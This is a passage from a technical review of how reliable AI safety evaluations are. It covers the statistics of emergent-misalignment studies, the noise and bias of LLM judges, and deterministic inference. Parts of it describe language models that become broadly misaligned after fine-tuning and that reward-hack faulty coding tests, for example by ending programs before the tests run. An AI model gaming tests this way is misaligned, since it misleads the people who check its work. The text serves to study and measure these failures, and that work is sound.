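They then tested 12 open models with two training seeds, 100 and 200. For each seed, they compared a version trained on insecure code with one trained on secure code. Each version completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and a language model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The table shows how far the insecure version scored below the secure one for the five models with a significant effect on at least one seed. The *p*-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the two versions were equally aligned.

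| Model | Parameters | Gap, seed 100 | Gap, seed 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 (*p* < 0.001) | 4.42 (*p* < 0.001) |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 (*p* < 0.001) | 1.21 (*p* < 0.001) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (*p* = 0.051) | 2.06 (*p* < 0.001) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (*p* = 0.205) | 2.29 (*p* = 0.010) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (*p* = 0.192) | 1.00 (*p* < 0.001) |

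Two models showed the effect on both seeds, and three showed it on only one. Schreiber and Goldstein count six models without the effect in their text but seven in their summary table. In the detailed results, six models showed no effect on either seed. The seventh, Llama 3.1 8B, showed none on seed 100 and has no result for seed 200, which explains the mismatch.

Schreiber and Goldstein call the effect inconsistent in the three models where it was significant on only one seed, but the same underlying effect can produce a significant result on one seed and a non-significant result on another. For Llama 3.1 70B, a gap of 0.99 with a *p*-value of 0.051 implies a standard error of about 0.5. If the standard error on seed 200 was similar, the two gaps differ by 1.07 with a standard error of about 0.7, which could easily be chance. The two gaps for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base are even closer relative to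 their standard errors. DeepSeek-V3.1 has the largest difference between seeds, 1.36 points, but counts as consistent because both of its gaps are far above zero.

A moderate effect would produce this kind of split anyway. If every training run had a 50% chance of giving a significant result, about half the models would show the effect on exactly one of two seeds, a quarter on both and a quarter on neither.

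Two seeds also give little information about how often retraining would produce the effect. At 95% confidence, the method's success rate could be as low as 22% if both runs succeed, and as high as 78% if neither does. The very low *p*-values come from comparing hundreds of answers from particular trained models, so they show that those models differ, but not that the next training run would give the same result.

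Schreiber and Goldstein's main recommendation is to stop training early, but the stopping point also depended on the seed. They looked for the last checkpoint at which the insecure version was not significantly less aligned than the secure one. For Qwen3-235B, this was step 24 of 40 on one seed and step 12 on the other. A developer who chose step 24 from the first run would have stopped too late in the second, but at step 12 of the second run the model had learned only about 75% of the coding task. A nonsignificant difference is also weak evidence of safety, because a test of 720 answers per model can miss a small effect.

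### Existence, size and prevalence

Emergent misalignment has appeared in models from several companies and after training on many kinds of data, so the evidence that it exists does not depend on a single random seed. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found it with several synthetic datasets and two human-written ones taken from a chemistry question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but both caused some.

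Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice under different learning-rate schedules, which set the size of each update during training. They looked for a schedule under which the model learned the advice equally well but ended up better aligned. Some schedules seemed better in small samples of answers, but the advantage shrank as the researchers collected more, so much of it was probably noise.

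In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) studied a related effect with three seeds. They trained models on answers that were appropriate in one setting, such as choosing farm animals by sex, and then asked about a setting where the same behaviour would be wrong, such as choosing employees. Misalignment rose in all 12 combinations of four models and three subjects. On gender equality, the average over seeds rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29–51% across the models, which is far too large an increase for the choice of seed to explain. On physical safety, it rose by only about 6 points in the two Llama models. These smaller increases are harder to judge because the paper reports averages without the spread between seeds.

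The size of an effect is harder to establish than its existence. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% after training on bad medical, financial and sports advice, respectively. Each rate comes from 1,344 answers, so sampling alone is unlikely to explain the 7-point gap between finance and sports. But each dataset produced only one fine-tuned model. If each rate varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, the difference between two rates would have a standard deviation of 5.7 points, and the gap could be chance. The results are therefore weak evidence that financial advice causes the most misalignment, though they are good evidence that all three datasets cause it.

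The misalignment rate also depends on the questions. Betley and colleagues reported a rate of about 20% on their eight main questions, chosen because they produced interesting answers, and about 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The rate also has to be compared with a baseline. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 5.9% of the model's coherent answers counted as misaligned. A similar rate after training on insecure code would therefore be poor evidence that the model became misaligned because the code was insecure.

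Prevalence is the least certain finding. Schreiber and Goldstein's headline figure of 17% is based on 12 models trained on one type of data, two of which became significantly misaligned. When they trained 12 models on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 became significantly misaligned, partly because some of the test questions are about harm and safety, which the medical data also involves. Even so, a single prevalence figure means little without the dataset and the test.

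In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on 13 datasets. Training on insecure code produced an average misalignment rate of zero across the models on Betley and colleagues' eight questions. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, so this fits Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that insecure code had a consistent effect only on models above 200 billion. But the same training increased discrimination on a more detailed test, so the result depends on what the evaluator measures.

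Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between model size and misalignment, while Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that their correlation depends on the very large models, which the other study didn't include, so both results could be right.

Domingues and colleagues trained each of their 104 fine-tuned models with one seed, and they note that their confidence intervals leave out variation between training runs. Averaging over 13 datasets reduces the effect of this variation. If retraining changed each result with an independent standard deviation of 0.05 on their scale, a model's average would have a standard deviation of only 0.014. The most affected model, Ministral 3 14B, scored 0.565 and the next scored 0.306, so Ministral would probably still rank first after retraining. Four models scored between 0.197 and 0.236,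 and retraining could easily reorder them.

### A pattern that came from answer length

Repeating a training run can't correct a flaw in data that every run shares. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. Risky advice made the model misaligned, as in earlier work. Safe advice then seemed to realign it within about 40 examples and to keep another round of risky advice from misaligning it again.

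But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. The original data might have produced the same pattern on every seed, because every run would have used the same long safe answers.

Rao and colleagues conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier papers claimed. Their experiment supports this more strongly for the recovery than for the misalignment, which they reproduced even after matching the lengths.

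### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. This adds another source of randomness, because the sampled answers become the training data, and the model can't learn a trick until one of its answers happens to use it.

This matters for research on reward hacking, in which a model gets the reward without doing the task. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to hack their coding tests also became misaligned more broadly. Jose and Stastny reproduced this with Llama 3.3 70B in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026). They gave the model 103 programming problems with faulty tests, along with hints about how to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. Misalignment rose when the model began to hack, but not in runs where it never learned to.

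They also tested two possible remedies. The first was an inoculation prompt, an instruction during training that describes hacking as acceptable in this case, so that the model doesn't associate it with bad behaviour in general. With this prompt, the hacking models scored about as well on alignment as models that had never learned to hack. The second was training the model beforehand on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented hacking as compatible with good behaviour. This raised misalignment scores, which ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs with neither remedy.

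Jose and Stastny checked this difference with a permutation test that counts each training run once, however many answers it produced. If the documents had no effect, any four of the nine runs would be equally likely to have the four highest scores. There are 126 ways to choose four runs from nine, and only one matches the actual result, so the *p*-value is 1/126, or about 0.008.

The same reasoning shows how many runs a study needs. With two runs per condition, there are only six ways to split the four runs between the conditions, so the lowest possible *p*-value in a two-sided test is 2/6, or 0.33, however large the difference. The minimum falls to 0.10 with three runs per condition and 0.03 with four. With only two seeds, Schreiber and Goldstein could not have found a significant result for a single model using this test.

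The benefit of inoculation prompts is less certain. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit in the models they trained. Jose and Stastny reused that team's misalignment tests but used different training environments, so running more seeds in either team's environments would not explain why their results differ.

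## How much of the variation comes from the judge?

A language model judge generates its verdict the same way as any other text, so a safety score can change even if every answer stays the same. If a judge samples its verdict and has a 70% chance of labeling an answer "harmful", it will label that answer safe in about three runs out of ten.

These random errors mostly cancel out over a large benchmark, but systematic errors remain. One judge may label too many answers harmful, or two judges may apply the same instructions differently. Either can move a score by several points, even if the evaluator repeats the grading many times.

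### Regrading identical answers

The cleanest way to measure a judge's random error is to give it exactly the same text more than once, so that the tested model can't be responsible for a change of label. Larsen could do this without extra runs because many of the greedy answers in the refusal study were identical. The judge was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku at its default temperature of 1.0.

Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer all five times on 643 prompts, and the judge gave mixed labels for one of them. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer all five times on 154 prompts, and the judge gave mixed labels for nine, or 5.8%. Across all temperatures, the judge gave different labels to 0.44% of pairs of identical Llama answers and 3.61% of pairs of identical Qwen answers. The judge and its settings were the same for both models, so an evaluator can't assume that a judge's noise measured on one model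 will be the same on another.

The nine Qwen cases are a minimum, because this check leaves out the 722 prompts with varying answers. If the judge's 5.8% rate of mixed labels also held for those prompts, about 42 more would have mixed labels, and the judge could have contributed to over half of Qwen's 81 flips. This estimate is rough because it rests on nine cases, and because identical answers may be easier or harder to judge than varying ones.

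The effect on an average is small. With two labels, the chance that two independent verdicts disagree is twice the variance of one verdict. A 3.61% disagreement rate therefore means a variance of about 0.018, which over 876 prompts gives a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.018}{876}} \approx 0.0045$$

or about half a percentage point. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a safety test for models that handle images as well as text, also found little random error. Its judge scored the same answers three times, and the scores varied little compared with the gaps between models. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, repeated its grading ten times and found the noise small enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but about as large as the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking.

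### Two judges, one set of answers

Larsen also had Llama 3.1 70B label the answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The two judges agreed on 89.1% of 35,005 answers. They would often have agreed by chance, though, because both labelled most answers as refusals. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement, and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected if each judge assigned labels at random in the proportions it actually used. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The Llama judge labelled 87.0% of answers as refusals and Claude 80.4%, so by chance they would agree on "refusal" for about 70% of answers. The other two labels bring *p<sub>e</sub>* to 0.71, and kappa is 0.62.

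The judges agreed much less often on the answers that matter most, those labelled as full compliance. Of the 3,453 answers that at least one judge gave this label, both gave it to only 1,417 (41%).

The disagreements also leaned heavily one way. Claude chose the more harmful label in 81% of them, which random error can't explain. The lean was stronger for one model than for the other:

| Refusal rate | Llama 3.1 70B as judge | Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge |
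|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | About 91% | 81.3% |

Larsen doesn't report the 91% directly, but it can be calculated from the totals. Qwen refuses about 8 points more often than Llama according to one judge and 2 points more often according to the other, a much larger difference than the half point of random error.

Some flips remained when Larsen kept only the answers on which the judges agreed, so judge disagreement can't explain all of the instability. Larsen warns against treating the drop in flips as a measure of judge noise, because discarding disputed answers also discards ones that really are borderline.

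### Close calls

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) deliberately chose hard cases, giving each of 29 tasks in areas such as writing, coding and ethics two good answers of similar quality. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each judged which answer in a pair was better, repeating the judgment 50 times at temperature 1.0. The study concerns general quality, but choosing between two close answers is somewhat like labeling a borderline safety case.

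On average, 86% of a judge's verdicts on a task matched its most common verdict for that task. At temperature zero, the figure rose to about 95%. The inconsistency was concentrated in a minority of tasks. For 8 of the 29, more than a fifth of a judge's verdicts differed from its most common one, while for about half the tasks the verdict hardly ever changed.

The two judges' majority verdicts agreed on 22 of the 29 tasks (76%, kappa 0.51). The 86% is the agreement between single verdicts and a majority, whereas each majority here combines 50 verdicts, which cancels most of the random error. Most of the disagreement between the judges is therefore systematic.

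Some of the apparent randomness within each judge may be systematic too. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, so a judge that favours whichever answer comes first would look inconsistent even if it drew no random numbers. This might explain why the verdicts on one task still split evenly at temperature zero, a split Yagubyan attributes to the server.

### Rewording the instructions

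The judge's verdicts depend on its instructions as well as the model behind it. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six evaluation methods that used the same underlying model and found that their agreement with human labels differed substantially.

When Yagubyan reworded the judging prompt without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Each majority came from only 20 verdicts, so some close majorities could have changed by chance. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) shows that having few verdicts per prompt inflates the apparent effect of wording.

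Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, avoided this by measuring the random error first. Their judges, run at temperature zero, read a written safety policy and records of AI agents at work, and labelled each record safe or unsafe. The researchers reran the same policy three times, then tried rewordings that three people had confirmed were equivalent. They also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change verdicts.

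| Judge | Same policy rerun | Equivalent rewording, beyond reruns | Strict policy replaced by lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1 points | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 points | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 points | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 points | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8 points | 59.0% |

The percentages are the shares of verdicts that changed. For DeepSeek, the most disruptive rewording only moved the policy's exceptions into a section at the front. It changed the verdict 9.1 percentage points more often than a rerun did.

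In Weng and colleagues' results, the lenient policy changed far more verdicts than any equivalent rewording did, and almost all of those verdicts went from unsafe to safe, as they should. These results don't support their conclusion that judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes "with comparable strength".

The researchers also report that when the wording changed but the meaning did not, 18% to 43% of each judge's changed verdicts were on clear cases. These figures include changes that a plain rerun would have produced. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest judge, was 31%, but rewording caused no more changes than rerunning did, so those changes may be only random error. The evidence against the four smaller judges is stronger, because on clear cases alone, rewording still changed between 2.7 and 6.5 percentage points more of their verdicts than reruns did.

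### Changing the language

In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six judges the same answers in English and in machine translations into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. Some answers gave advice or made decisions in areas such as finance and hiring. Others responded to requests about violence, crime or self-harm.

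In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled a Hindi answer unsafe because it lacked warnings, but labelled the English original safe even though it lacked them too. On the advice answers, Claude Haiku 4.5's safety verdicts matched across languages 80% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's always matched, but only because it gave every answer the same verdict.

We can't tell from these figures how much of the variation comes from language. The judges ran at their default temperatures, and the study has no reruns of identical text for comparison. Translation may also have altered some answers.

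The disagreement between judges is clearer. On English advice, pairs of judges gave the same safety verdict 73.8% of the time, no more often than chance would predict. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa that works for more than two judges, was −0.04. On violence and similar topics, they agreed 92.0% of the time, with an alpha of 0.60.

Judges can have high raw agreement even when their verdicts don't show which answers are worse. Suppose five judges label every answer safe and a sixth labels every answer unsafe. Ten of the 15 pairs of judges always agree, so raw agreement is 67%. The real data partly followed this pattern, because Claude Haiku labelled most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give it.

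### How judge errors change a score

Let *a* be the true share of harmful answers. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers that it labels harmful, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly labels harmful. The harmful answers contribute TPR × *a* to the score and the harmless ones contribute FPR × (1 − *a*), so

$$\text{expected score} = \mathrm{TPR}\times a + \mathrm{FPR}\times(1-a)$$

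Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally safe systems can get different scores. Both systems give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The scores they give imply these error rates:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of harmful answers | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
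| Expected score | 0.46 | 0.60 |

System A's expected score is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46. B looks 14 points worse because the judge misses more of A's harmful answers and wrongly flags more of B's harmless ones. Even if B's true rate fell to 0.45, making it the safer system, its expected score would be 0.57, still above A's. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* points out that unequal judge errors can reverse the ranking of two attacks in the same way.

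Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which two judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with people on a larger scale, using human labels for 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. The answers came from attacks on four open models. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. One of the attacks generates many answers and keeps the one that a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before correcting for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

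On a subset of these answers, half of them harmful, four other judges were right only slightly more than half the time. This understates their accuracy in an ordinary test, because the subset left out the plain refusals that are easiest to label.

### Why repeating the judgement doesn't help

In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, the true value of both scores is 0.50, but the judge's own tendencies produce averages of 0.46 and 0.60. Regrading each answer many times and averaging the verdicts would bring the scores closer to those averages, not to 0.50.

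Taking the majority of a judge's repeated verdicts can make errors more likely. If a judge labels a harmless answer "harmful" 70% of the time, the majority of 11 verdicts will be wrong 92% of the time. Yagubyan found that 11 verdicts were enough, on average, to recover a judge's 50-verdict majority with 95% probability. This helps remove random error, but the judge's majority may itself be wrong.

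Adding other judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that when three of its four judges mislabelled an answer, the fourth usually did too. One judge's accuracy fell to 17% when the other three were wrong.

Removing the bias takes trusted labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people label a sample of answers, using it to estimate the judge's error rates, and then solving the formula for the true rate:

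$$a = \frac{\text{score} - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}$$

For system A this gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 0.50, and for system B (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.50. Applying A's error rates to B would instead give 0.73, so each system needs its own human labels unless the judge makes the same errors on both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when TPR and FPR are close, because dividing by their small difference magnifies errors in the estimates.

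A judge's error rates can transfer badly from one set of answers to another, even within one project. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested their panel of model judges on 859 human-labelled answers. The panel missed 16.4% of the harmful answers and flagged 37.9% of the harmless ones. At those rates, the benchmark would report 37.9% harmful answers even if every answer were harmless. It reported 18.65% under attack, which the correction would turn into an impossible −42%. The judges must have made far fewer false alarms on the benchmark than on the labelled sample, so the published error rates can't be used to correct the published score.

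Maple and colleagues advise against treating the score as a precise estimate, and rely more on grades, which divide each system's score by that of a reference system. They expect this to absorb part of the error shared by all systems. Subtracting two scores would cancel a shared false positive rate, but dividing them doesn't. Suppose the judge has a true positive rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 10% on every system. A reference system with a true rate of 2% would score 11.5%, and a second system with a true rate of 8% would score 16%. The second system is four times as harmful, so its grade should be "Poor", but the benchmark would grade it "Good" because its score is only 1.4 times as high.

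## Should safety tests be run deterministically?

Safety tests should be repeatable, but repeatability doesn't require one fixed answer per prompt. Software for running open models can now reproduce sampled answers exactly, though it runs somewhat slower when it does. The leading commercial services don't offer this, so outside evaluators can only repeat the sampling and compare how often each result occurs.

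### Ways to remove the variation

The simplest way to run a safety test deterministically is to send one request at a time, so the batch size never changes. This leaves most of the GPU's capacity unused, but may be good enough for a few hundred prompts.

Batch-invariant kernels keep the order of addition the same at every batch size. For matrix multiplication, Thinking Machines used a single kernel configuration for every batch, which was about 20% slower than the standard library. For attention, it fixed the size of the pieces each text is split into instead of the number of pieces, so a text of 1,000 positions always divides into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however busy the GPU is.

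Thinking Machines timed batch-invariant inference on one GPU, with Qwen3-8B writing 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. The default version of vLLM took 26 seconds. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and an improved attention kernel cut that to 42, which is 62% longer than the default. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, another popular program for running open models. These figures are from 2025, and DeepSeek's later success with batch-invariant kernels suggests that the slowdown is shrinking.

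Batch-invariant kernels guarantee the same answer only on the same type of GPU and the same software version. LayerCast, a method from Yuan and colleagues, aims for similar answers across different hardware. It stores the weights in 16 bits and converts each one to FP32 just before using it, so all the arithmetic has FP32's smaller rounding errors. LayerCast used 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers differed across batch sizes and GPU set-ups. Because some still differed, an auditor who needs every answer to match can't rely on it.

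*LLM-42* has the server generate a few dozen tokens with its ordinary fast kernels, then check them by running them through the model again in a single forward pass of a fixed size, adding dummy tokens if there are too few. Most kernels use the same order of addition whenever the input has the same shape, so this second pass always rounds in the same way. The server keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, uses the second pass's token there and regenerates the rest. It also replaces the stored attention numbers with those from the second pass, because small errors in them could change later tokens.

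Checking takes little compute because one pass covers many tokens, while generation needs a pass for each token. Across eight workloads in which every request had to be repeatable, the server regenerated at most 11% of tokens.

The main advantage of the *LLM-42* method is that a server can apply it to selected requests. In one test, a server handling 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, the total fell to 415 with SGLang's deterministic mode, which slowed all the requests, and to 911 with *LLM-42*. Selective use would suit a company that serves auditors and ordinary customers on the same machines. It matters less to a team testing an open model on its own server, where every request needs to be repeatable.

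*LLM-42* is a prototype, and its speed tests cover only Llama 3.1 8B. Each check briefly pauses every request on the server. The method also can't reuse stored results from earlier turns of a conversation, which would slow down tests of agents.

### What vLLM and SGLang support

vLLM's batch-invariant mode once required an NVIDIA GPU from the H100's generation or newer. It now also supports NVIDIA GPUs back to the A100, some of AMD's Instinct GPUs and Intel GPUs. vLLM has validated the mode on dozens of models, including large mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3. Batch size can still affect the result when a model is spread over several GPUs and the numbers that the GPUs add together don't fill a multiple of 16 bytes, but none of the validated models has this problem.

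SGLang's deterministic mode originally worked only for models without a mixture of experts. The current manual page, *Deterministic Inference*, includes a mixture-of-experts example and lists attention kernels for NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Huawei hardware.

Evaluators should check that these modes work on their own machines. In *Batch-invariance*, a university seminar report, Yang, In and Zhang (2025) tried vLLM's first batch-invariant version on several small models, and none was batch-invariant. A developer's post, *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, describes a vLLM test that failed intermittently on NVIDIA's L4 GPU with the mode on, but passed on other hardware.

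LMSYS tested for determinism in a way that is easy to repeat. It sent the same prompts 50 times in varying batches and counted the distinct answers to each. One prompt produced 18 distinct answers in normal mode, but in deterministic mode every prompt produced the same answer each time.

### What commercial providers allow

Users of the leading commercial models have much less control, and none of the three largest providers promises identical answers.

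OpenAI has deprecated its seed setting. According to its *Create chat completion* page, OpenAI makes "a best effort" to return the same result for the same seed, but "Determinism is not guaranteed". Each response can include a system fingerprint, a code that helps users notice changes to OpenAI's servers. The page still lists a temperature between 0 and 2, but notes that newer reasoning models may not support every setting. *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, includes an error message showing that a GPT-5 model rejected a temperature of 0.1 and accepted only the default of 1.

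Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and some values produce an error. The same advice applied to Fable 5.1. LiteLLM, a company whose software connects to many providers' models, lists any non-default temperature or top-p as an error for that model.

Google still offers a seed, but Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes it as a best effort too and does not guarantee deterministic output.

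An outside evaluator therefore can't run a greedy test of Fable 5.2, but can still send each prompt many times and keep the answers. When a provider fixes the temperature, all evaluators sample at the same one as other API customers.

### The arguments for and against

The strongest reason to run safety tests deterministically is that it makes mismatched results easier to interpret. Suppose a developer reports that an open model refused 790 of 876 harmful requests, and an auditor counts 783 refusals. With ordinary sampling, a gap of seven could easily be chance. If the developer used deterministic kernels and published the settings, the auditor should get the same 876 answers. Even one different answer would mean that the weights, settings or hardware differed, or that someone made a mistake.

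Determinism also helps researchers learn why an answer changed. Kadadekar changed only the kernels and the refusal flips disappeared, which showed that the standard kernels had caused them. Similarly, a developer who changes a system prompt and reruns the same seeds knows that any new answer comes from the new prompt.

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue against making determinism the default. They point out that a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so a single fixed answer per prompt hides most of its behaviour. They are especially concerned about rare harmful answers, which a single deterministic run will usually miss. They also argue that optimising for one fixed output per prompt may teach models the quirks of the test.

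They distinguish three goals. Bitwise determinism means identical output every time. Distributional reproducibility means the frequencies of different answers stay the same, even if individual answers vary. Semantic stability means the meaning or outcome stays the same when the wording changes. They consider the last two more important for most purposes, but accept that bitwise determinism is very useful for debugging and some audits.

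Most of Joshi and colleagues' objections apply to greedy decoding or to collecting only one answer, not to deterministic kernels. Their definition of bitwise determinism rules out sampling, but vLLM and SGLang can reproduce an answer sampled at a temperature above zero with the same seed. They also object that a model can look reliable on standard prompts and then fail on paraphrases. Evaluators can detect those failures by testing paraphrases, with or without deterministic kernels.

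The variation from ordinary kernels also can't replace sampling, because rounding differences usually change the chosen token only when the top candidates are nearly tied. If a model gives "Sure" a 1% chance and the start of a refusal 99%, greedy decoding will choose the refusal no matter how the server groups its requests.

A better objection to deterministic kernels is that the product's own server may not use them, so the test would cover a slightly different system from the one users get. The effect on an average is probably small, because batching rarely flipped a label in Kadadekar's studies, but it's a reason to repeat part of the test on the product's server.

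### A prompt that works once in a hundred draws

Suppose a model complies with a harmful request in 1% of its sampled answers. If a million people send that request, about 10,000 of them get harmful help.

A greedy test would almost certainly show a refusal. Repeating it a thousand times on deterministic kernels would produce the same refusal every time, so we would learn nothing about the 10,000.

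Greedy decoding can also make a model look less safe than it is. Suppose a model's answers to a harmful request start with "Sure" 40% of the time, "I" 35% of the time and "Sorry" 25% of the time, and it complies only after "Sure". The model refuses 60% of the time when sampled, but under greedy decoding it always starts with "Sure" and complies.

Sampling finds the 1% behaviour if there are enough draws. The chance of seeing it at least once is 63% with 100 draws and 95% with 300. But a second team that also takes 300 draws could see anywhere from zero to six harmful answers, and will see none about 5% of the time. If the first team reports four and the second reports none, neither team can tell from the counts alone whether the model has changed.

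### Recording the seeds

Combining the two approaches solves this problem. The evaluator uses deterministic kernels, samples at the temperature that users get, and records a different seed for each of the 300 draws. If seeds 41, 187 and 260 produce harmful answers, an auditor with the same set-up can rerun those three and get exactly the same text. The auditor can then try 300 new seeds to check whether the rate of harmful answers is similar.

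The evaluator has to change the seed for each sample. Like vLLM, SGLang has a default seed in deterministic mode, so someone who sends the same prompt 300 times without setting a seed gets the same answer 300 times.

Using one seed for a whole benchmark can distort the measured compliance rate. Suppose a model complies with each of 1,000 prompts only if the first random number is above 0.99. If the software turns the same seed into the same first number for every prompt, the model complies with either all 1,000 or none. With a different seed for each prompt, it complies with about ten, which matches the true rate of 1%.

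Teams should also choose their seeds by a rule set in advance, such as using seeds 1 to 300. If random sampling gives a benchmark score a standard error of one point, a team that tries 20 seeds and reports the best score would gain about 1.9 points from luck on average. An auditor who reran the test with new seeds would catch this, and would also see whether a developer had tuned the model until it gave safe answers on the published seeds.

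Deterministic kernels are slower, so a team gets fewer draws in the same time. With a 34% slowdown, the time needed for 300 ordinary draws allows only about 223, which raises the chance of missing a behaviour that appears in 1% of answers from 5% to 11%. A team that only wants to estimate a rate may do better with fast kernels and more draws. It can store all the answers and use deterministic kernels only when it needs to investigate a change.

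### Reading the probability directly

A model calculates a probability for every token, so an evaluator might try to read the chance of a refusal without sampling any answers. The exact formula is

$$P(\text{refusal}) = \sum_{y \in R} \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *R* is the set of answers that count as refusals, and *y<sub>t</sub>* is the token at position *t* of answer *y*. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of one answer, and adding these up over *R* gives the probability that the model refuses. There are far too many possible answers to compute the full sum, so in practice the evaluator looks at the first token or the first few.

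For example, suppose the first token is "Sure" with a probability of 0.4% and "I" with a probability of 99.6%. After "I", the next token is "can" 0.6% of the time, and the model goes on to help. Otherwise it is "can't", and the model refuses. The chance of compliance is

$$0.004 + 0.996 \times 0.006 \approx 0.01$$

Estimating from the first token alone would give 0.4%, less than half the true figure. Later tokens can also reverse the outcome, since a model may start with "Sure" and then refuse, or start with "I can't" and then give the harmful details.

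The method is still useful for detecting small changes. A single forward pass gives the 0.4% directly, while estimating it by sampling with a standard error of 0.1 points would take about 4,000 samples. Fu and colleagues found that rounding barely changes probabilities close to 0 or 1, so the reading is also fairly stable. An evaluator could use the method to find prompts where compliance is unusually likely, then sample those prompts heavily.

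It works less well on reasoning models, whose first token opens a chain of thought and is little help in predicting whether the model will refuse. Commercial services also limit it. OpenAI returns probabilities for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position. Anthropic doesn't let developers write the start of Fable 5.2's answer, so they can't test what the model would do after a chosen opening.

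### What a report needs to state

A reader may want to reproduce the same answers, or to run the test again and see whether the rate is similar. The first takes more information:

| | To get the same answers | To estimate the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact weights | Exact weights, or the dated model name and the dates of the test |
| Input | Full text, with system prompt and chat format | The same |
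| Decoding | Temperature, top-p, top-k, token limit and reasoning setting | The same |
| Sampling | Seed for every answer | Number of answers per prompt, and how they were combined |
| Server | GPU type and number, software version, number format and kernels | Software version and number format |
| Judge | Exact version, instructions, decoding settings and seeds | Exact version, instructions and measured error rates |

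Without batch-invariant kernels, the first column would also have to include the batch size at every token. Yuan and colleagues recommend that teams with enough computing power sample several times and report the average with error bars. They recommend FP32 for teams that can do only one greedy run.

For an attack test, readers also need to know the number of attempts per request and the number of separate searches. For a claim about a training method, they need to know the number of training runs.

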